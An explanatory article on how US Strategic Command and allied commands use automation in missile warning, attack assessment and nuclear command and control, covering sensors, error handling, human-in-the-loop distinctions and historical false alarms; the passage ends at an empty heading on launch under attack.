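# Automation in US Strategic Command's warning, readiness and nuclear operations, and its limits

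## What Strategic Command does and where machines come in

United States Strategic Command (STRATCOM), based at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, is the military headquarters that plans American nuclear operations and would direct them if the President ordered a strike. Its plans draw on the three forces of the nuclear triad: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. Computers help at nearly every stage of the work. They distinguish a rocket's heat from the background, pass reports between headquarters and carry messages to the forces. US policy leaves the decision to use a nuclear weapon to a person, the President.

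STRATCOM, one of the military's combatant commands, directs the crews but does not own the weapons. The Air Force and the Navy recruit, train and equip the crews. The officer who heads the Air Force's bomber and ICBM organization also commands STRATCOM's air component, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the command. STRATCOM's predecessor, Strategic Air Command, ran the bombers and ICBMs from 1946, while the Navy ran its own missile submarines. In 1961 a joint staff produced the first plan that combined both services' weapons against a single set of targets. STRATCOM replaced Strategic Air Command in 1992.

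Strategic Command lists its current missions as strategic deterrence, nuclear operations, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, global strike, and missile threat assessment. Missile threat assessment is a smaller job than the missile warning mission the command once held.

### Who runs missile warning

In September 2011 STRATCOM issued an instruction on missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director examined it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). Under the instruction, STRATCOM supplied missile warning, nuclear detonation detection and space surveillance to allies, to the regional commands and to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses whether North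 America is under attack. STRATCOM also stood ready to assess a missile attack itself if the responsible command could not. Hayes warns that a newer instruction may have replaced this one, so it is stronger evidence about 2011 and the basic design than about today's procedures.

STRATCOM held all this because the Pentagon had folded the military's space missions into it in 2002. Those missions later moved in stages to the new U.S. Space Command. The Congressional Research Service dates that command's independence to 2018, but its commander told the Senate in March 2026 that it had been re-established six and a half years earlier, which points to 2019. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM to Hand Missile Warning, Defense Responsibilities to SPACECOM* (2019) reports that in April 2019 General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, described a plan to hand over management of warning sensors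 and satellites. Responsibility for missile defense moved in April 2023. Until then, SpaceNews reported, Space Command managed the warning satellites and STRATCOM managed the sea-based and ground-based radars for missile defense.

Whiting (2026) told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* that Space Command is now responsible for missile warning and missile tracking, and that its sensors followed more than 6,000 launches worldwide in 2025. The Space Force, a service rather than a combatant command, supplies the people who operate the satellites and radars. STRATCOM is among those who use the data. Shaw (2022) wrote in *United States Space Command's Role as the Global Sensor Manager* that the infrared satellites give the first alert of any launch to all the combatant commands, national leaders and some allies.

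STRATCOM still helps judge whether a missile launch is part of an attack. When missile defense moved to U.S. Space Command in 2023, U.S. Strategic Command's *USSPACECOM Assumes Missile Defense Mission* (2023) specified that STRATCOM and NORAD would keep the warning and attack assessment mission. That mission relies on the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA), the certified combination of sensors, computers and people that warns national leaders of an attack. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, makes NORAD's commander responsible for assessing attacks on North America. It makes STRATCOM's commander responsible for validating missile warnings for the rest of the world and assessing attacks on US and allied satellites. The handbook is older than the 2023 transfer, and the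 part about satellites may no longer hold.

NORAD is easy to confuse with U.S. Northern Command. Guillot (2026), who commands both, distinguished their duties in testimony in March 2026. NORAD gives the U.S. and Canadian governments tactical warning and attack assessment. Northern Command is purely American, and its crews operate the interceptors that would try to shoot down an incoming missile.

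The Pentagon has its own command center, the National Military Command Center. The Department of Defense describes it as the primary facility, serving the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and monitoring the nuclear forces every day. A President's order would go to that center and from there to the forces. STRATCOM's center at Offutt lets its own commander direct operations and manage the forces from day to day. Two types of aircraft provide backup. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can take over as a national command post. The E-6B backs up STRATCOM's center and relays orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews.

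Cortino and Murphy (2026) write in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, that at least one of the four E-4B aircraft is always in the air. Official descriptions do not support this. According to the handbook that the primer cites, an aircraft is continuously ready to take off within minutes, and the U.S. Air Force describes at least one E-4B, with its team, on alert around the clock at one of many bases. An aircraft on the ground, unlike one already in the air, needs warning to escape an attack on its base, so the survival of this backup depends on the warning system working in time.

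### The President's order and the system that carries it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, equipment and procedures through which the President directs nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites an estimate of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which belong to several services, commands and Pentagon offices. Cortino and Murphy describe a patchwork that grew over decades as each military community added what it needed. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernizing NC3 would cost $154 billion over ten years.

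After a 2018 review, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made STRATCOM the single operational commander for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The services and defense agencies still manage the individual systems, so STRATCOM is accountable for the performance of much equipment that other organizations buy and run. A warning may begin in a Space Force satellite, pass through NORAD's assessment and reach STRATCOM's commander as a few lines on a screen, and no single organization operates the whole path.

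The Pentagon divides NC3 into five functions. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces. Planning means preparing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons and other forces. Decision-making covers the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons. Force direction carries out a decision to strike, stop a strike or disable weapons. Force management is the everyday work of assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) names the same five, so the division dates back to at least 2007. Cortino and Murphy caution that in a crisis the five would overlap as people worked under time pressure with conflicting information.

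Only the President can authorize the use of a nuclear weapon, a power known as sole authority. The Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the combatant commanders, including STRATCOM's, may advise, and the President may consult allies, but the President does not need anyone's agreement. "Human control" therefore has an unusually narrow meaning at the top of the system, because one person decides based on what others and their machines have reported.

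Everything below the President has to meet two demands. The weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and they must never go off or launch otherwise. Positive control is the assurance that crews will carry out a valid order, and negative control is the assurance that nobody can use the weapons without one. Measures that strengthen one can weaken the other. An additional lock or confirmation helps prevent an unauthorized launch, but it can also fail when the order is real. An additional message route makes a real order more likely to arrive, but somebody then has to guard that route against false ones. Automating a step may likewise strengthen one kind of control while weakening the other, so asking whether it makes the system "safer" in general is not very useful.

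Positive control also has to survive an attack, so NC3 has two layers, according to the handbook. The everyday layer has better facilities and faster links. The layer beneath it, which the Pentagon calls the "thin line", is the set of connections that should keep linking the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman and designated commanders whatever happens to the rest of the system.

In rough outline, infrared satellites first detect the heat of a rocket. Radars may then pick up the missile in flight, giving a second report from a sensor that works on different physics. Computers collect and correlate the reports, while staff watch automated displays and confirm what they see by talking to the sensor sites. NORAD's commander uses the sensor data and personal judgment to assess how likely it is that North America is under attack. The assessment goes over an emergency conference to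 the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Advisers explain what a nuclear strike could achieve and what it would lead to. If the President orders one, the forces receive the order as an Emergency Action Message (EAM), a coded message in a preset format, which crews check and carry out. An ICBM can reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes, so a decision to launch before the warheads arrive would have to be made within that time.

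### Three things that people call automation

This work has relied on computers since at least the 1950s, when the air defense system SAGE linked control centers for fighters and anti-aircraft missiles through one of the first computer networks. "Automation" in nuclear command now covers at least three things, which fail in different ways.

Much of the automation consists of fixed rules. A programmer writes down what the software should do with each kind of input, and the software does that every time. Hayes quotes an example from the 2011 instruction. To make delivery more likely, sensor sites sent each report to the correlation center along two paths, a fast one that might not survive an attack and a slower one built to survive longer. The center would then receive the same report twice, so a function called duplicate message elimination removed the slow copy once the fast one had arrived,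 without anyone having to approve the deletion. The rule is simple enough to read and test, and if it goes wrong, it is because its author failed to foresee some case.

Automatic relay means passing a message from one computer to another without a person reading it out or retyping it. The 2011 instruction lists computer-to-computer transmission, alongside voice, as a way of notifying command centers. A relay does not check the content of a message, so it delivers a mistaken report as quickly as a correct one. A relay can also fail. If the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado were out of action, the instruction required sensor units to pass their data by voice, in set formats.

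A machine learning model gets its behavior from being fitted to a large number of examples, rather than from rules that someone wrote. Engineers can measure how often the model is right on cases like its examples, but they cannot read its reasoning as they can read a deletion rule, and they know much less about how it will treat a case unlike anything it has seen. This makes machine learning an awkward fit for missile warning. The 6,000 launches that Whiting reported for a single year would give a model plenty of practice at recognizing rockets, but none at recognizing a nuclear attack on the United States, since there has never been one.

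It is hard to tell from public statements how far machine learning is used in this chain. Whiting told the Senate that Space Command had strengthened its use of artificial intelligence and machine learning in command and control, that it would "aggressively operationalize" them, and that it was experimenting with the Maven Smart System, a military data platform. General Anthony Cotton, STRATCOM's commander until late 2025, said that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions and would keep a person in the loop. These statements indicate a general direction but don't place a learned model at any particular step between a satellite and a launch crew. Hayes supposes that AI applications "no doubt" already supplement the warning system, which is plausible, but he gives no example.

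Because of this distinction, a policy promise about artificial intelligence may not apply to the deletion rule or the relay. Those older kinds of automation are the ones the released documents show in use.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe how much control a person has over a machine's action. A human is in the loop if the system cannot take the action until a person chooses it. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself and a person can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can choose the action or stop it.

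The first two differ in what happens when the responsible officer does nothing, whether because the officer is asleep, confused, cut off or dead. The action goes ahead if the officer is on the loop, but not if the officer is in the loop. Two arrangements can differ in this way even if they have the same screen, officer and training.

All three arrangements can exist inside one system. In the theater warning network of 2011, which gave fast warning to forces in a region, operators were in the loop for missile reports in peacetime because they had to take two separate actions before a report went out. A relay that forwards alerts by itself while an operator watches, with a switch to cut it off, would put the operator on the loop. The duplicate filter had nobody in or on the loop. Requiring a person to approve every deletion would slow the warning down and probably add mistakes. The statement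 "there is a human in the loop" can therefore be true or false only of a particular action, not of NC3 as a whole.

Official wording is not always clear about which arrangement applies. The 2011 instruction's definition of detection allowed the "sensor system and or operator" to generate and release a notification to command centers. A person is in the loop if the operator releases it, but at best on the loop if the sensor system does. Cortino and Murphy report that the United States, in its contribution to a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, argued that "human in the loop" obscures what autonomy is, because many systems already in common use involve very little human interaction. This is a fair objection to the phrase as a slogan, but a weaker one to the definitions above, as long as they are applied to a single action at a time.

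In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the US government promises to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions. The word "informing" means the promise covers the warning the President receives as well as the work of launch crews, and machines do more of the work in warning than in launch.

### Four questions for each step

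To find out what a person really controls, one can put the same four questions to every step:

1. What does the machine do unprompted?
2. What must a person do?
3. What happens if that person does nothing?
4. What happens if the machine is wrong or silent?

The duplicate filter is a small test case. It deletes the second copy of a report without anyone having to act. If it misses a duplicate, one missile can look like two. If it mistakes two separate reports for copies, it deletes a real one. If it stops working, duplicates pile up and someone has to sort them by hand, when there may be very little time.

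The answers for the President's order are nearly the opposite. Under the stated policy, no machine originates it. The President must choose to give it and crews must act on it, so if the President does nothing, there is no order to carry out. The fourth question is the hard one here, because communications can fail in two ways that threaten different kinds of control. An outage can keep a valid order from reaching the crews, which is why the E-6B exists as a relay. A communications error could also present a crew with what looks like an order when the President has given none.

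## Detecting a missile launch and reporting it

A missile warning normally begins when an infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust. The satellites now in service track a missile mainly while its motor is burning, which is only a few minutes for an ICBM. In that time, software and operators on the ground have to distinguish the rocket from other bright infrared sources, work out where it is going and alert the right people.

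STRATCOM divided this work into three roles in its 2011 instruction on missile warning, which Hayes quotes. Detection means identifying an event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, against a noisy background. Discrimination means analyzing characteristics such as location and direction of travel to separate events that threaten US interests from the rest. Notification means sending the results to command centers in enough detail to answer who, what, when and where.

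STRATCOM acknowledged that in each role, the ability to do the job is tied to a rate of anomalous reports. The balance can be adjusted, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." If engineers lower a sensor's brightness threshold, for example, it detects smaller and dimmer missiles but also picks up more glare. Raising the threshold removes the glare but may cause the sensor to miss a real missile. Even software that examined a million bright spots a day and mistook only one in a million for a rocket would average one false report a day.

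### From the satellite to the ground station

The heat data now come from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Its main satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, matching the Earth's rotation so that they can watch the same regions continuously. Each carries two sensors, one of which operators can direct at areas of interest. Other SBIRS sensors are on satellites in elongated orbits and cover smaller areas for part of the time, according to Space Operations Command's *SPACE WARNING SQUADRONS* (2022), a directive on the duties of the Space Force's warning units. In the Taiwanese news report *美太空軍退役逾半世紀預警衛星 新世代部署延宕恐現戰力空窗*, 林 (2026) counted six of the geosynchronous satellites and four of the other sensors in service.

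Relay stations pass the data to the Mission Control Station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where the 2nd Space Warning Squadron works. Software there must first discard background signals, which STRATCOM says include the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Hayes adds that aircraft afterburners can also trip the sensors. Successive detections of one hot spot then form a track, numbered to identify the event in later messages.

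The next step is typing, or identifying the kind of missile. The passages Hayes quotes make the crew responsible for errors in this step but don't specify how much of the work software does first. Theater warnings also had to include an estimated time to impact and the point or area at risk, with updates as better data arrived.

Software can predict where a missile will land because gravity largely determines its path after the motor stops. The software projects the rest of the flight from the missile's position, speed and direction at that moment, so small errors in those measurements can cause large errors in the predicted impact point. Over a short flight, range varies with the square of the speed, so measuring the speed 1 percent too high adds about 2 percent to the predicted range, or 10 kilometers in 500. On a 10,000-kilometer flight, the Earth's curvature magnifies the error, and the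 same 1 percent shifts the predicted impact by more than 400 kilometers, so an early prediction may identify the correct continent but not the correct city.

One satellite measures only the direction of the hot spot, which could lie anywhere along a line. In stereo coverage, a second satellite views the hot spot from a different angle and supplies another line. The missile is where the two lines cross.

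Telling missile threats from other launches depends partly on knowing which launches to ignore. STRATCOM counted as a missile threat any event that could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, allies, or US forces and security interests elsewhere. It put planned American and Canadian launches in a separate category, along with scheduled foreign launches from American or Canadian test ranges. It sorted these further by whether the sensors would probably detect them and whether they could become reportable. A launch schedule is a simple and effective filter, but only for the launches listed on it.

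Crews get plenty of practice with ordinary launches. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, compared with hundreds in a day during some recent wars. Crews have the least time to take a second look at an odd track on busy days.

### Two standards for the same rocket

The Buckley station feeds two networks. Strategic warning goes into ITW/AA, the certified system that informs national leaders. Theater warning goes through the Theater Event System to forces in the region, mainly so they can protect themselves. STRATCOM treated these as separate systems in 2011, although they shared satellites and ground equipment.

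Users of missile warning tolerate different amounts of error. A short-range missile can land within minutes, so theater commanders adopted a strategy that STRATCOM called "assured" warning. They prioritize the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accept more false reports as a result. This is sensible for people near the target, because a false alarm means a few minutes in a shelter, while a late warning leaves them outside when the missile lands.

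STRATCOM saw "little room for error" in strategic warning and required reports to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. A false report could influence a President's decision about nuclear weapons.

Hayes calls the repeated demand for unambiguous information "often misleading if not delusional", since real information is usually degraded. He is right about any single sensor. Space Operations Command warned in a 2022 directive that satellite data cannot by themselves provide unambiguous strategic warning, and it treats the satellites and radars as separate systems that both help to confirm an attack. Read this way, the demand applies to the whole chain, which is more reasonable. But the four requirements still conflict, because an operator who waits for more data can be more accurate but is less timely.

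The shared equipment also weakens the separation between the two standards. Hayes points out that a fault in a common satellite or ground station could affect both networks at once. Assigning a missile the wrong type could also spread an error from one network to the other because, as STRATCOM noted, the type prompts particular actions at the operational and strategic levels.

### Releasing the report

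In the theater network, a person had to send the report, judging by STRATCOM's definition of a missed theater event as one "not released by an operator." STRATCOM's general definition of detection did not specify whether the sensor system or its operator released the notification.

STRATCOM wanted to reduce inadvertent releases, and the two actions required in peacetime could be as simple as pressing the release button twice. Hayes cautions against confusing this with the two-person rule. One operator performs both actions, so the procedure guards against an accidental press but does almost nothing to stop an operator who mistakes solar glare for a rocket.

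In a crisis or war, the site commander could let operators release a report with one action instead of two. Hayes attributes this option to the short flight times of theater missiles, which fits the idea of assured warning, although the rule as he quotes it gives no reason. An operator must still act before a report goes out. But dropping the second action removes a protection against slips when crews are under the most strain and recipients are most ready to believe an alarm. It probably saves a second or two per report, which would add up only with many missiles in the air.

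The two-action rule applied to theater units. It is not evidence that strategic reports required two actions or that today's software works the same way.

Voice reports went out alongside the data. The unit that first detected a missile opened a conference call and reported whether there was one launch or several, the country nearest the launch point and, if the theater's plans required it, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center heard this at the same time as the forces in the region. Its staff then used all the information they had to decide whether the event was real. They described the worst case, identified anything they knew to be false and ended with a summary.

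The forces therefore heard the first report before the center had checked it, which STRATCOM accepted for the sake of speed. The person running the call polled the participants one by one. If someone did not respond, the person running the call carried on and tried to reach them by another line. STRATCOM expected some users to be too busy to reply during a real attack. If the Missile Warning Center could not join, the unit that had opened the call took over and had to give the summary.

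### The radars

A missile rising from a distant launch site starts below the horizon of the radars that guard North America, so radar usually supplies the second report. Radar can detect a missile even after its motor stops burning. It also measures distance directly, by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes, which improves the prediction of where the missile will land.

Space Operations Command's directive lists seven ground-based radars. They include Upgraded Early Warning Radars on Cape Cod and in California, Alaska and Greenland, and an older radar in North Dakota. In 2011 the Cape Cod and Alaska sites still had an earlier model. The crews watch for missiles launched from land or submarines and track satellites, and several of the radars also supply data for missile defense, so the radar software has to distinguish a warhead from thousands of other objects, most of them harmless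 and in orbit.

When a radar track matches the satellite's, two different kinds of sensor support the warning, which is called dual phenomenology. The results go to the Missile Warning Center and to NORAD for assessment. Separate sensors in space detect nuclear explosions, so they would provide evidence only after a weapon had gone off.

### When a report is wrong

STRATCOM's instruction defined four kinds of reporting error for the theater network:

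| Error | What happened | What the crew had to do |
|---|---|---|
| False report | The crew released a report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the release criteria | Send a cancellation at once, by data message and by voice |
| Mission failure | A missile event met the criteria and no operator released it | Hayes quotes no corrective step |
| Double release | One unit reported the same missile under two track numbers | Cancel one message and confirm the real missile by voice |
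| Mistyping | The final report gave the wrong type of event | Update the report, reopen the voice conference and explain the cause in the daily report |

The filter that deletes duplicate messages would presumably let through both messages in a double release, because they have different track numbers and so are not copies.

Cancelling a false report works only if the crew realizes the mistake and the recipient hears about it before acting, which no procedure can fully guarantee. A late cancellation usually does little damage in a theater, but far more is at stake in the strategic network. That is a good reason to hold strategic reports to the stricter standard.

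If a system fault was causing the errors, the unit had to prevent further false reports and could, if necessary, disable its own means of sending reports. Doing so would also stop real warnings, and forces in the region would then have to rely on other units for them. The instruction left the crew to decide when sending no warnings was less dangerous than risking more false ones.

### Coverage grades and the fallback to voice

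Commanders also need to know how much the sensors can currently detect. STRATCOM graded infrared, radar and nuclear detonation detection systems by the share of a defined threat area that each type covered. Green meant 75 percent or more, yellow 25 to 74.9 percent, and red less than 25 percent.

A green grade could therefore hide a substantial gap. Suppose infrared and radar each cover exactly 75 percent of the same threat area. The two parts that they miss could be different quarters, so the area covered by both might be only half of the whole:

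75% + 75% − 100% = 50%

Both systems would be green, yet a second kind of sensor might be unable to confirm a launch in half of the area. The actual overlap would depend on where the gaps lay, and a commander could not determine it from the colors alone.

The theater network had a stricter standard for green. For its infrared sensors, an area was green only with 100 percent stereo coverage, meaning that two satellites could observe every part of it. Each theater unit's overall grade was the worst of its grades for sensors, processing and communications, so a unit with perfect satellite data but a broken data link was not green. If a change in its grade lasted more than two minutes, or looked likely to, the unit had to report the outage, the cause and the expected time of repair.

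For strategic warning, STRATCOM ran a main control station and a second one built to survive an attack. It also had a plan in case neither station could process and send warnings. The plan included rules for releasing reports, identifying missile types and making voice reports on time, but STRATCOM redacted how crews would carry it out. "Voice tell", defined separately, meant the spoken reports that sensor units would make if data lines or computers failed. Spoken reports can keep warnings moving when computers fail, but they are slow, and the people reading, hearing and writing them down can make mistakes that a data link would not.

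Hayes guesses that the redacted procedure may rely on "walkers", whom he takes to be staff who move between consoles to collect and reconcile information. The definition of voice tell doesn't support this. A "walker" could instead be a kind of object that the sensors detect, since Hayes's notes mention Fast Walker, a project that used infrared satellite data on Soviet Backfire bombers. He also lists likely contents for ten redacted measures of theater warning performance, such as message delay and the time left before impact. These are plausible, but they don't come from a list published by STRATCOM.

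### What has changed since 2011

Some of the equipment described in the instruction has since been retired. The Defense Support Program (DSP), a series of missile-warning satellites begun in 1970, was still supplying data in 2011. Mobile theater ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan could that year receive data directly from as many as three DSP satellites. The Space Force announced on October 1, 2026, that it had retired the last two DSP satellites (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Any current rule on stereo coverage must work without them. The three roles and the error categories do not depend on a particular satellite and may well have survived, though STRATCOM could have changed the procedures around them.

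The geosynchronous warning satellites that will replace SBIRS should detect smaller missile threats, but they are behind schedule. In June 2025 the Space Force expected the first launch no earlier than March 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). A later plan set the launch for May 2026, but Gizmodo reported that a booster problem on the Vulcan rocket put that date in doubt. The satellite was finished in January 2026, four months late. The program also had roughly $340 million in extra sensor costs, which Inkstick, relaying federal auditors' findings, attributed to engineering problems and complex software. By November 2026, 林 had reported that launches could slip to as late as 2029.

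In its 2027 budget request, the Space Force proposed canceling two polar missile-warning satellites meant to cover the far north, in favor of satellites in lower orbits. Northrop Grumman was developing the polar satellites for launch in September 2028 and September 2030, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Again Moves To Terminate Next-Generation Missile Warning Polar Satellite Program*.

The largest expansion should come in those lower orbits. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a plan for at least 300 to 500 satellites in low Earth orbit, with another group in medium orbit, to complement the few high ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the first launch for the medium-orbit constellation had been delayed from late 2026 to spring 2027. Satellites closer to the Earth should be able to follow a missile for longer, including after its motor has stopped. They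 will also produce far more data than crews could sort by hand, which makes the ground software more important.

The Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) is software meant to bring data from many kinds of sensor into one system and give operators clearer displays. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who manages the program, says in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that the old ground system alone could not process the amount of data operators would receive.

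Part of FORGE is already in use. On September 23, 2025, the Space Force accepted a second delivery for operations at the 11th Space Warning Squadron, according to FORGE's developer, SciTec (2025). This squadron develops new uses for infrared data and supplies information about regional events. The 2nd Squadron, which runs the main warning operation, was due to start using FORGE by early 2027. Space Systems Command, which buys the equipment, was still paying for other parts in 2025. It awarded SciTec $259 million for more processing software and BAE Systems $151 million for a prototype that would control the new satellites. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Space Force also planned an interim version to avoid leaving those satellites without a ground system.

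Colonel Stevie Medeiros, another FORGE manager, described matching an SBIRS detection with information from a ground radar, which should give operators a better track. But a radar is a useful check on a satellite partly because the two can fail separately. If a single program processes both before an operator sees either, a fault in that program could corrupt both reports in the same way. FORGE's officials do not dwell on this risk. Operators would keep more of the check if they could still see the radar's original track beside the combined one.

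### Machine learning in the warning software

The public record for 2025 and 2026 contains more plans for machine learning in missile warning than evidence of its use. Space Systems Command promised that the FORGE software delivered in September 2025 would improve sensor processing, extend tracking and speed up detection, but it did not mention machine learning. Software with fixed rules can make all three improvements, so the announcement does not show whether FORGE uses a learned model.

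Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, go further and judge it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated into NC3. They expect it to combine sensor data in strategic warning, reduce false alarms and confirm threats sooner. Their evidence includes agreements between AI companies and the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Those agreements show official interest in AI for nuclear matters, but the laboratories do not run the warning system, and testing a language model on research problems is very different from using one to process satellite data before it reaches NORAD. Any filter can reduce false alarms by ignoring more faint signals, so a buyer would also need to know how many real launches the new one missed.

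The clearest plan dates from September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software to identify space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the tool should combine radar and other sensor feeds, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence. It should display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two, and give each alert a confidence score. Proposals were due on September 24, so the tool was not yet in service, and Peck does not report that it would become part of the certified ITW/AA system.

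The confidence scores would need careful testing, because a score of 90 percent is useful only if about nine in ten such alerts are right, and engineers have no real nuclear attack to check that against. The request also asked for alerts that could support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated workflow, with direct connections to other machines. If a company builds such a system, the same software could hold alerts for a person to review in one unit and send them straight to another computer in another unit.

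## Judging whether a warning is real

Sensors and their crews can report that a missile is in flight and roughly where it will land. Under US procedure, a commander then judges whether the report is true and whether the missile is part of an attack, and may have only a few minutes to do so.

### Who makes the assessment

STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, divided responsibility for assessments by place and kind of event. NORAD's commander assessed only attacks on North America. Regional commanders reported on attacks against US forces, allies and interests in their own areas. STRATCOM's commander assessed attacks on US spacecraft, nuclear explosions above the atmosphere and other events in space. He also took over if a regional commander could not make an assessment. Space Command may since have taken over assessing the space events.

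Before NORAD's commander judged a warning, a staff section called the Missile and Space Domain matched the reports with one another, worked out the characteristics of the possible attack and sent a recommendation to the commander, STRATCOM and the Pentagon. Each nuclear explosion needed its own assessment, even after a commander had answered "yes" to an earlier one. Without that rule, a commander who had confirmed one explosion might assume that every later report belonged to the same attack.

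Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, recommended that the officer who judges whether the country is under attack should not also be responsible for the response. The two senators had investigated a series of false alarms for the Armed Services Committee. They admitted that the question had received little formal study, but nobody they asked disagreed. STRATCOM's backup role fits poorly with this advice, because when STRATCOM steps in for another command, the headquarters that would direct a nuclear strike also judges the warning that could lead to one.

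### The ladder of conferences

The fullest public descriptions of how commanders confer date from the early 1980s. Four command posts took part: the NORAD post in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) post in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. They could hold three kinds of conference, each bringing in more senior people than the last.

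A duty officer at any of the four posts could call a missile display conference. Most of these were routine, such as those called because a repositioned sensor might produce odd data. Others dealt with a detection that might threaten North America. In those cases, NORAD's operators telephoned the sensor site and asked what its own screens showed, according to Marsh's 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. If the site saw nothing, the operators looked for a fault between the site and NORAD.

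If the site's screens agreed with NORAD's, NORAD's commander called a threat assessment conference. It brought in senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order steps to protect the forces, such as preparing bombers to take off. NORAD's commander also stated high or low confidence that the threat was real. High confidence required detection by more than one kind of sensor.

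The President joined only at the top of the ladder, in a missile attack conference. As of 1985 nobody had ever called one.

Marsh published NORAD's own counts for seven years:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
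| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

That makes 999 conferences on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences. By 1983 the duty officers were evaluating a possible threat about five times a week. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it is poor evidence that the danger was growing. Marsh also reports that by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm the report. A fault that had once led to a threat assessment conference might no longer do so, which means the absence of these conferences after 1980 does not prove that the danger had gone away.

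Two of the six threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launch. In March 1980 Soviet crews fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Marsh writes that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases, which cannot be right for these two.

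The 2011 instruction mentions "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences, so the conference ladder had probably survived under new names. Hayes knows of no public counts for recent years.

### The minutes left

Marsh also estimated how much time the conferences would take. The figures below are based on the assumptions that each conference takes about a minute and that a radar confirms the launch as early as it can, 5.5 minutes after liftoff. The times for the two middle conferences follow from those assumptions.

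| Point in the process | Minutes to impact, ICBM (30-minute flight) | Minutes to impact, submarine missile (12-minute flight) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 28 | 10 |
| Missile display conference opens | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Threat assessment conference opens | about 26.5 | about 8.5 |
| Missile attack conference opens | about 24.5 | about 6.5 |
| President starts to decide | 23.5 | 5.5 |

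Marsh allowed at least three minutes for crews to receive an order and launch American ICBMs. The President would then have 20.5 minutes to decide in an ICBM attack, and 2.5 minutes if the missile came from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore. Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic, given the shock and confusion that a real order would cause. That would leave 17.5 minutes for the ICBM attack and none for the submarine missile. If the submarine were 500 miles offshore, the President would have no time to decide under either assumption.

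Officials at the time expected to have less than 20 minutes. Brzezinski believed the President would have three to seven, according to a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, quotes the memoir in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Another Archive posting, *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, describes a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon, probably the Mount Hebo alarm. Odom told Brzezinski that the report made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes."

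The longer estimate applies only if the attack uses only ICBMs. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts well before the ICBMs arrived. Flight times have changed little since 1985, although the equipment for conferring has changed.

### Launch under attack

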